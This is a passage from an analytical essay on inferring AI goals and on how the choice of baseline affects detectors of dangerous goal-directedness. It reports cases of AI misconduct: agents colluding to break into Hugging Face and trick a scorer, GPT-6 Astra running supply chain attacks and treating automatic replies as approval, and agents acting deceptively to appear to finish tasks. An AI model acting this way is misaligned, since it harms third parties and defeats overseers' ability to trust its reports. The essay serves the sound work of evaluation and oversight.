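Kosoy suspects that the utility function is somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, but thinks one can probably resolve this arbitrarily, or perhaps with a risk-averse rule. Mistakes could be hard to undo. Kosoy lists as a weakness of the proposal that a sufficiently confident AI system would defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She suggests adding a separate safeguard against catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance.

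The interest-relative reading creates a further problem for superimitation. If purposes determine the right baseline, a helper should presumably choose the baseline that fits the user's purposes. But it is trying to infer those purposes and needs a baseline to do so, so it would have to choose one before it knew which was right.

### When can a helper guess?

Suppose Ada cycles to work. She stands out for spending little compared with her colleagues, who drive and spend their evenings at the gym, and for keeping fit compared with her neighbours, who take a free bus and never exercise. An AI helper has narrowed her goal to saving money or getting exercise. The table gives invented payoffs, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0 and the best action for each goal is worth 10.

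| What the helper does | If Ada wants to save money | If Ada wants exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Services her bicycle for free | 8 | 8 |
| Replaces her ride with a free lift | 10 | −20 |
| Spends her savings on a personal trainer | −20 | 10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the helper can only service the bicycle or do nothing, it can pick either of the two goals at random, because servicing the bicycle is better for both. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state more generally that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

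When all four actions are available, choosing a goal arbitrarily is dangerous. A helper that settles on "save money" as Ada's goal will arrange the lift, which is worth −20 if she cycles for exercise. A risk-averse helper, which chooses the action with the best worst case, will service the bicycle and give up at most 2 points. But if someone steals the bicycle, the risk-averse helper will do nothing.

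The helper could instead weight the two goals and choose the action with the highest average payoff. The lift beats servicing the bicycle once "save money" has more than about 93 per cent of the weight. In Kosoy's scheme, each extra bit of score doubles a goal's weight, so a lead of four bits is more than enough. A change of baseline moved some of the twenty-step robot's scores by more than 20 bits.

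Risk aversion doesn't remove the dependence on a baseline, because the baseline affects which possible goals the helper takes into account. If it compares Ada only with her colleagues, it may never consider that exercise could be one of her goals, and the lift will look safe. We could ask the helper to consider several baselines, but then we have to decide which ones to include. We also need a common scale for the goals, since utilities have no natural unit.

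A list of goals that is too long makes the helper useless. If the list includes a goal and its exact opposite, any action that is better than doing nothing for one goal is worse for the other, so no action has a better worst case than doing nothing.

### Does Ada want what she gets?

A goal and its opposite can both fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, and the planner turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. A pair can explain a policy π only if p(R) = π.

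Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input, so that p(R) = π for every R. Ada's cycling therefore fits a wish to save money, a wish to waste it, or no wish at all, even if we know what she would do in every situation.

A helper that knows nothing about the reward function R can't rule out high regret by choosing its policy carefully. Regret is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the worst possible.

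An obvious response is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem. We can calculate the policy from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
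- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

The second pair uses the contrived utility function. A reasonable account of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture and support it mainly with qualitative arguments.

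Even if we found the reasonable pair, we could reverse the sign of its reward function and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back before planning. The new pair would produce the same policy and take only slightly longer to describe, but its reward function would attribute the opposite preferences to the person. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer either pair.

The theorem doesn't involve a baseline, so this ambiguity isn't a form of baseline dependence. Kosoy's goal score avoids the ambiguity by adding the assumption that a system does better at its goal than most policies drawn from the baseline. Nearly every random chess policy is at least as good at losing as a competent player, so "lose" gets a g close to 0. The score also penalizes the length of the goal alone, so we can't hide the policy in the planner.

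Kosoy's score relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption, meaning a premise about rationality or rewards that we can't derive from observation. They think any successful method needs some assumption of this kind. Kosoy's is plausible for skilled agents, but people also want things they are bad at getting.

### Do people have utility functions?

Some people would object that there is no utility function for a helper to find, because experiments show that human choices are inconsistent. Kosoy is unconvinced, partly because she suspects that much of this research wouldn't replicate, but mainly because people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. Someone who learns about a bias often changes their behaviour, which suggests that the bias wasn't part of what they wanted.

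She also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good or safe is already assuming that people have values, at least approximately. She compares this assumption to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use in their calculations even though we can't say exactly which particles belong to the sun. People may turn out to contain several agents, or to have preferences that change over time, but Kosoy would start by modelling a person as a single agent and see how well that works.

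The comparison with the sun works only if the uncertainty is small relative to what matters. A slightly different boundary barely moves the sun's centre, whereas a different baseline changed Ada's apparent goal from money to exercise. Kosoy's argument gives us reason to treat people as having values, but it doesn't show that those values form one utility function or that we can recover it from behaviour.

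Her point about irrationality also relies on people's judgement of which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. But they cite evidence of disagreement too. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, changing the order of questions changed people's answers about their own values.

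### Rewards with the same average

Skalse and colleagues show that even if we know exactly how a system plans, its reward function may be only partially identifiable, meaning that some other reward functions would produce the same data however much we collected.

An action might lead to result A half the time and result B the other half. The rewards for A and B could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or −90 and 100. The average is 5 in each case, so a system that maximises expected reward behaves the same way for all three.

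Changing the baseline can't help here, because every policy has the same expected utility under all three reward functions, so g is the same for all three.

The ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the action starts to lead to A every time, its reward could be 5, 10 or −90. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, data of this kind don't constrain its average reward there at all. The theorem assumes that the reward can vary with the result of an action. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

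Superimitation is vulnerable to the same problem, because the imitator is useful only if it can bring about results that the original couldn't. We watched Ada choose among ways of travelling to work, but we never saw her choose between a free lift and a personal trainer. Kosoy's measure has some protection, since it uses the whole policy and a prior over many environments. But her conjecture that a perfect agent's policy would identify its utility function almost uniquely turned out to be false.

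We don't know exactly how people plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how inaccurate a model of planning can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about rewards. It notes that most methods assume people are nearly optimal apart from random errors, although human errors are often systematic.

They also mention earlier work on mistakes about which options a person had, which can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. This is the error closest to a bad choice of baseline. If we wrongly think that Ada could have taken the free bus, we may conclude that she is cycling for exercise. We can find out whether the bus stops near her house, but there may be no similar fact about Ada that determines a baseline's probabilities.

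### The wasp in the sugar trap

An observer can mistake a system's ignorance for a desire. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. "It wants sugar" explains this fairly well, but "it wants to be in the trap" scores higher on many ways of rating explanations, because it also predicts where the wasp ends up.

The goal score can produce the same error, much as it ranked "keep the bishops" above "win" for the chess program. Suppose half the policies in the baseline find as much sugar as the wasp does, only one in 1,024 ends up in a trap, and the two goals have descriptions of equal length. Then "enter the trap" scores 9 bits higher than "find sugar".

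A different baseline might correct this result, such as one that includes only policies possible for an animal that can't recognise traps. If every such policy that found as much sugar as the wasp also ended in the trap as often, "find sugar" would have at least as high a g as "enter the trap". The essay proposes a more direct remedy, adding the system's limits to the explanation. For example, the wasp wants sugar and doesn't know that it won't get out. These limits can include how far ahead a system plans, what it can observe and what it wrongly believes, and each one makes the explanation more complex.

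The essay also describes an animal that can't tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. Suppose a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100. If one plant in 25 is poisonous, the average berry is worth about −2, so the animal sensibly avoids them all. An observer who can tell the plants apart might conclude that it dislikes sweet berries.

The essay accepts that such assessments depend on the observer's model of the world, and calls this position relativism. It doesn't follow that the wasp's goal depends on the observer's interests. If we put an open dish of sugar water beside an unbaited trap, someone who wants to protect wasps and someone who wants to kill them would learn the same thing from the wasps' choice.

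### What 500 outcomes reveal about a language model

We can ask a language model what it prefers, which we can't do with a wasp. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each of 23 language models, all now superseded, two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order.

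They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Their method treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted function predicted choices more accurately for larger models.

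The study compares outcomes with one another, not policies with a baseline, but chance is a natural point of comparison for its consistency test. If a model chose at random between each pair, any three outcomes would form a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) a quarter of the time. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of such triples did. The researchers also found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages or placed them after long passages of computer code. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

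The goal score for these answers depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model answers all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes according to a single ranking, which takes at most about 3,770 bits to describe. The goal "choose the higher-ranked outcome" therefore scores about 121,000 bits with a uniform baseline over possible answers, but roughly zero with a simplicity baseline, because the policy of answering by the ranking takes no more bits to describe than the goal does.

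The simplicity baseline gives the more sensible result here. Choosing "A" or "B" requires no ability to bring about any outcome, and a program that looked up each outcome in a stored ranking would never produce a cycle. The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the models' answers follow a stable order, but much weaker evidence that the models pursue the outcomes they rank highly.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested free-form answers, asking, for example, which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the rankings carry over to other kinds of question, although the models were still only saying what they would choose.

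Some models answered "A" in both orders of the options, and others answered "B" in both, mainly when they had no clear preference between the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split. We could also say that a model that keeps answering "A" likes the letter A. The researchers exclude that interpretation by defining utility only over outcomes, much as MacDermott and colleagues excluded the contrived function by restricting the variables. They have a good reason to average, since it improved predictions of answers not used to fit the function, and people with different purposes can check that improvement.

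Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. On such a curve, multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds about 2.3a of utility, so a moderate gap between two countries' curves corresponds to a large ratio of lives.

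According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny preferring one country's people when someone asks it directly. On the interest-relative reading, the denial and the fitted curve could both be correct, for different purposes. The denial would suit a developer who wants to know what the model will tell users, and the curve would suit one who plans to let it rank aid projects. On the fixable-flaw reading, at most one of them describes what the model values. We would learn more by giving the model real work in which the two predict different actions.

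## What follows for detecting dangerous goal-directedness?

A developer or regulator may only want a warning when a model works towards something harmful, such as getting into systems it has no permission to use. A simple detector would calculate g for the harmful goal and raise an alarm if g exceeded a fixed threshold, but whether the alarm sounds can depend on the baseline.

### One behaviour, two alarms

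Suppose an AI agent does office work on a company's network. In 20 of 100 test tasks, it opens other people's accounts without permission because that is quicker. The candidate goal is "get into other people's accounts", scored by the number of tasks in which the agent does so. The alarm sounds at 10 bits. All the numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Policies that get in at least as often | g | Alarm? |
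|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 40 | Yes |
| Equally capable AI agents | 1 in 2 | 1 | No |

With the random baseline, a detector flags this agent, but it would flag many others too. Random commands almost never open an account, so a single accidental intrusion could trigger a flag. A detector that looked for any goal with a high g would find one in almost every competent system, because random commands don't produce working spreadsheets either. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which uses random choice as its zero point, would also give a reliable spreadsheet agent a high score.

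When the test compares an agent with equally capable agents, it misses the dangerous tendency because that tendency is common among them. The alarm sounds only if at most 1 in 1,024 of them get in at least as often as the agent under test. When the tendency spreads from 1 in 1,024 agents to half of them, g falls from 10 bits to 1, even though the agent under test hasn't changed and companies that use such agents are in more danger than before.

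Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. Since g uses only the order of the results, all the scores would stay the same if every agent broke in twice as often. With a threshold of 1 bit, the alarm would sound for the half of the agents that break in most often, even if the worst of them broke in only once in a million tasks. Mixing the baselines doesn't help much either. If each supplied half the policies, about a quarter of the mixture would break in as often as this agent, which gives a g of only 2 bits.

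Equally capable systems are also scarce. If the baseline consists of eight equally likely models, including the one under test, g can't exceed 3 bits, so an alarm set at 10 bits can never go off. The set of comparable models also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol had been OpenAI's leading model for such work until Astra replaced it in September 2026, and by December Sol was no longer a suitable peer.

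### Comparing effort with ability

A model can fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

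GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R_c is the best average result that a system with the model's capabilities could achieve. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it fully uses its capabilities. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged those capabilities.

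The tests took place in a text-based world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had a typical error of 10 per cent. In another, the model was given the heights and had to plan two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the two towers, while the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands.

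To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first tested each skill separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose what looked like the best tower. If the model built lower towers than this simulated builder, it wasn't fully using its ability.

The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but both seemed to fall a little short on the measuring task and the combined task. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure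 each block several times, then measured each block once.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, yet did no better than other models when they had to plan the arrangement first. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than equally successful models with less building skill. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the scores measure a lasting trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

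These scores also depend on the baseline. With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. Suppose model A averages 16 and could reach 17, while model B averages 15.6 and could reach 16. With random choice as the baseline, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. If the baseline is instead a lazy policy that averages 15.5, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.2, so their order reverses. The goal stays the same because it is an input to the formula. A generous estimate of ability, R_c, also lowers the score.

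Everitt and colleagues note that their method needs tasks that divide naturally into smaller ones, and that it assumes models put more effort into the small tasks than into the large one. If a model puts little effort into either, the method will underestimate its ability and overstate its goal-directedness. They also couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested, and results from building block towers may not generalize well to other work.

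The score is also an uncertain sign of danger. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system will use unsafe means to reach a long-term goal only if it is excessively goal-directed. But their formula counts only the result, so a model that gives up some height to obey a safety rule would score lower than one that ignores the rule. A model with no rules to break could score 1 and be harmless. The tests measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so they can't detect a harmful goal that nobody gave it.

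Arghal and colleagues addressed part of the problem in their grid experiments by testing the model's capabilities first and then altering the grids. Its performance held up when the changes left the task equally hard and fell when they made it harder. We would expect this from a system with a steady aim and limited skill.

### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about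 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The agents may have been trying to steal solutions to their tasks, or to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. METR concluded that the second motive seemed to be the main one.

The agents' stated reasons support this, but not decisively. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could give several reasons, so these totals hardly help to distinguish the two explanations. An AI model classified the primary motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and as finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

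The agents' beliefs are better evidence. Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and so none to steal. They had also worked out the answers the scorer expected, but thought it would check their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. An agent that wanted only the answer could have stopped there, while one that wanted a passing score still had a reason to study the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. As with the wasp in the sugar trap, their behavior makes sense only once we know what they were wrong about.

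The agents' interest in Hugging Face also declined when they found nothing there that would help them trick the scorer. This would be strong evidence if nothing else had changed, but many of their runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

The simpler explanation that each agent cared only about passing its own test fits the evidence less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, and METR didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But the evidence is mixed, because some of the agents that took these risks thought they had already lost their chance of passing.

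METR reached its conclusion without a baseline, by comparing what each explanation implied about the agents' beliefs and choices. A detector based on g would have run into the problem of the office agent. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack, so joining has a g of less than 0.16 bits with that group as the baseline. With all the agents OpenAI launched (at least 20,000) as the baseline, g is at least 4.8 bits. But most of those agents never found the board, so much of the difference may reflect opportunity.

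The agents' motive made little difference to the damage at Hugging Face, but it matters when designing the next test. Better protection for the solutions might have stopped agents that wanted to steal them. Removing the impossible tasks, or making clear how the scoring worked, might have more easily deterred agents that were trying to trick the scorer.

### When is a rate high?

Counting harmful acts avoids the problem of distributions over policies. Before Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulation where it could attack software outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

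We can state those rates without a baseline, but we need a comparison to call them high. Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's and far above what anyone would accept from a human security tester, so it is high by either standard. Sol's rate is high compared with GPT-5.5's and low compared with Astra's. A bank deciding whether to use Sol has little reason to care that Astra is worse. It would do better to compare Sol's rate with the rate of attacks it could tolerate.

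A rate also depends on the conditions under which a model is tested. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. Astra often requested permission and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI considered the main limitation of the results.

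OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48 per cent for Sol and 0 per cent for Astra. Both sets of tests compare Astra with Sol, so a different baseline can't explain the reversal. The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, and each model may be safer in some of them. A buyer would need to know which test is more like the work the model will do.

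Even the total number of runs can affect the impression a rate gives. After agents acted outside their limits in another set of tests, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found such actions in 10, or about 8 per cent. Sol acted outside its limits in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent), and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 (about 21 per cent). The combined figure makes Mythos 5 look safer than it was in these tests and Sol look more dangerous.

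### Can we ignore the goals?

Perhaps we can judge whether a system is dangerous without deciding what it wants. On the argument from effects, a system is dangerous if it reliably causes harm even when its circumstances change, whatever the status of its goals. This covers much of what worries people about goal-directed systems, which is that they find another way when someone blocks the first.

Suppose two office agents each get into other people's accounts in 20 of 100 tasks, always by the same route. The company closes that route and repeats the tests. The first agent gets in once in 100 tasks, while the second finds other routes and gets in 18 times. The second is harder to stop, and we can discover this without a baseline. Someone who thinks goals are interest-relative and someone who thinks the measures are flawed would get the same results from these tests.

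The company still has to choose which routes to close and what counts as harm. These choices resemble the experimenter's choice of trials in Kenton and colleagues' test, where people can usually agree that a wider range of trials is more informative. People with different interests may care about different harms, but they can look at one another's results and agree on what the agent did.

The usual reply is that nobody can test every situation, so we need to know a system's goal to predict what it will do in a new one. AISI also said a full assessment requires finding kinds of failure that earlier models hadn't shown, and Help Net Security quotes it as calling this "an urgent and open technical question". For example, if the Hugging Face agents wanted to trick the scorer, they would probably have left the company alone once they knew their answers were enough to pass. If they wanted access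 to as many systems as possible, knowing this would have made little difference. We can't tell which prediction is right from the number of agents that joined the attack.

This reply is right that we need to generalise from the tests, but the generalisation doesn't have to name a single goal. In a progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. We can use that finding to predict similar behaviour on a new hard task without deciding whether the agents want to succeed or only to look successful. METR based its assessment on incidents, the incentives in training and other evidence, and gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure a model's tendencies.

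We can also keep several possible goals in mind and run tests where they predict different actions. Evidence from inside the model may help narrow the list. This is harder for situations we can't safely test in advance, such as giving an agent control of a power grid for the first time. In those cases, I think it's reasonable to plan for the most harmful goal that still fits the evidence, even if another has a higher goal score, because a lead of a few bits under a debatable baseline is a poor reason to dismiss a catastrophic possibility.

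### Whose baseline should a detector use?

On the interest-relative reading, whoever runs a safety test should choose a baseline that suits the harm at issue, and disclose the choice and the reason for it. For the office agent, we could use human staff doing the same tasks, since they can finish the work but occasionally open the wrong account. If a quarter of them do this at least once in 100 tasks, one intrusion has a g of 2 bits. If only one in 4,096 does it in 20 tasks or more, the agent's behaviour has a g of 12 bits. The alarm at 10 bits would then sound for the agent but not for an ordinary mistake. A company choosing between two AI agents has a different purpose and might reasonably compare them only with each other.

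The fixable-flaw reading supports using one standard baseline, or a provisional one until researchers find the right one. Regulators could then compare results from different developers, and nobody could avoid an alarm by describing their purposes differently. But a poor standard would cause the same mistake everywhere. If the standard were the average model on the market, a tendency that most models shared would never set off the alarm.

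In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose a standard scale of agency that would measure how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Probes would measure each of these from the model's activations, and operators could use the same method to turn each one up or down. Regulators would require tests before release, set stricter limits for sensitive work and cap the agency of all systems. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet built or tested the scale.

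Their scale would need a reference population too. One unit is one standard deviation in a probe's output across a set of calibration tests. If those tests contained more varied behaviour, the standard deviation would be larger and the same model would look less extreme. A regulator could make results comparable by setting the calibration tests in law, but someone would still have to show that the scale tracks the harm in question. Stricter limits for hospitals won't help if the scale barely measures what makes a model dangerous in a hospital.

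Developers also have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their model look good. Suppose a new model goes beyond its authorised limits in 24 per cent of tests, and its predecessor did so in 48 per cent. The developer can truthfully say that the new model is half as likely to overstep. Such comparisons are common and often useful. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. But almost any model looks good compared with a predecessor that behaved badly, so a customer deciding whether a model is safe enough to use also needs the rate itself.

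The interest-relative reading doesn't excuse a developer who chooses a baseline to get a low score, because wanting to sell a model or avoid blame doesn't justify the choice. Someone who holds the fixable-flaw reading would say the developer used the wrong baseline. People who hold either reading would object if a developer tried ten baselines and published only the lowest score, so both groups have reason to ask developers to commit to a baseline before they see the results.

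Anyone who wants to check the score by recalculating g under another baseline needs to know which alternative policies did at least as much harm as the system, so naming the baseline afterwards isn't enough. Developers would have to publish the rate for every model they tested, along with the instructions, the safeguards in force and the runs they left out. A bank could then use its own staff as the baseline instead of the predecessor, if it had tested the staff on the same tasks.
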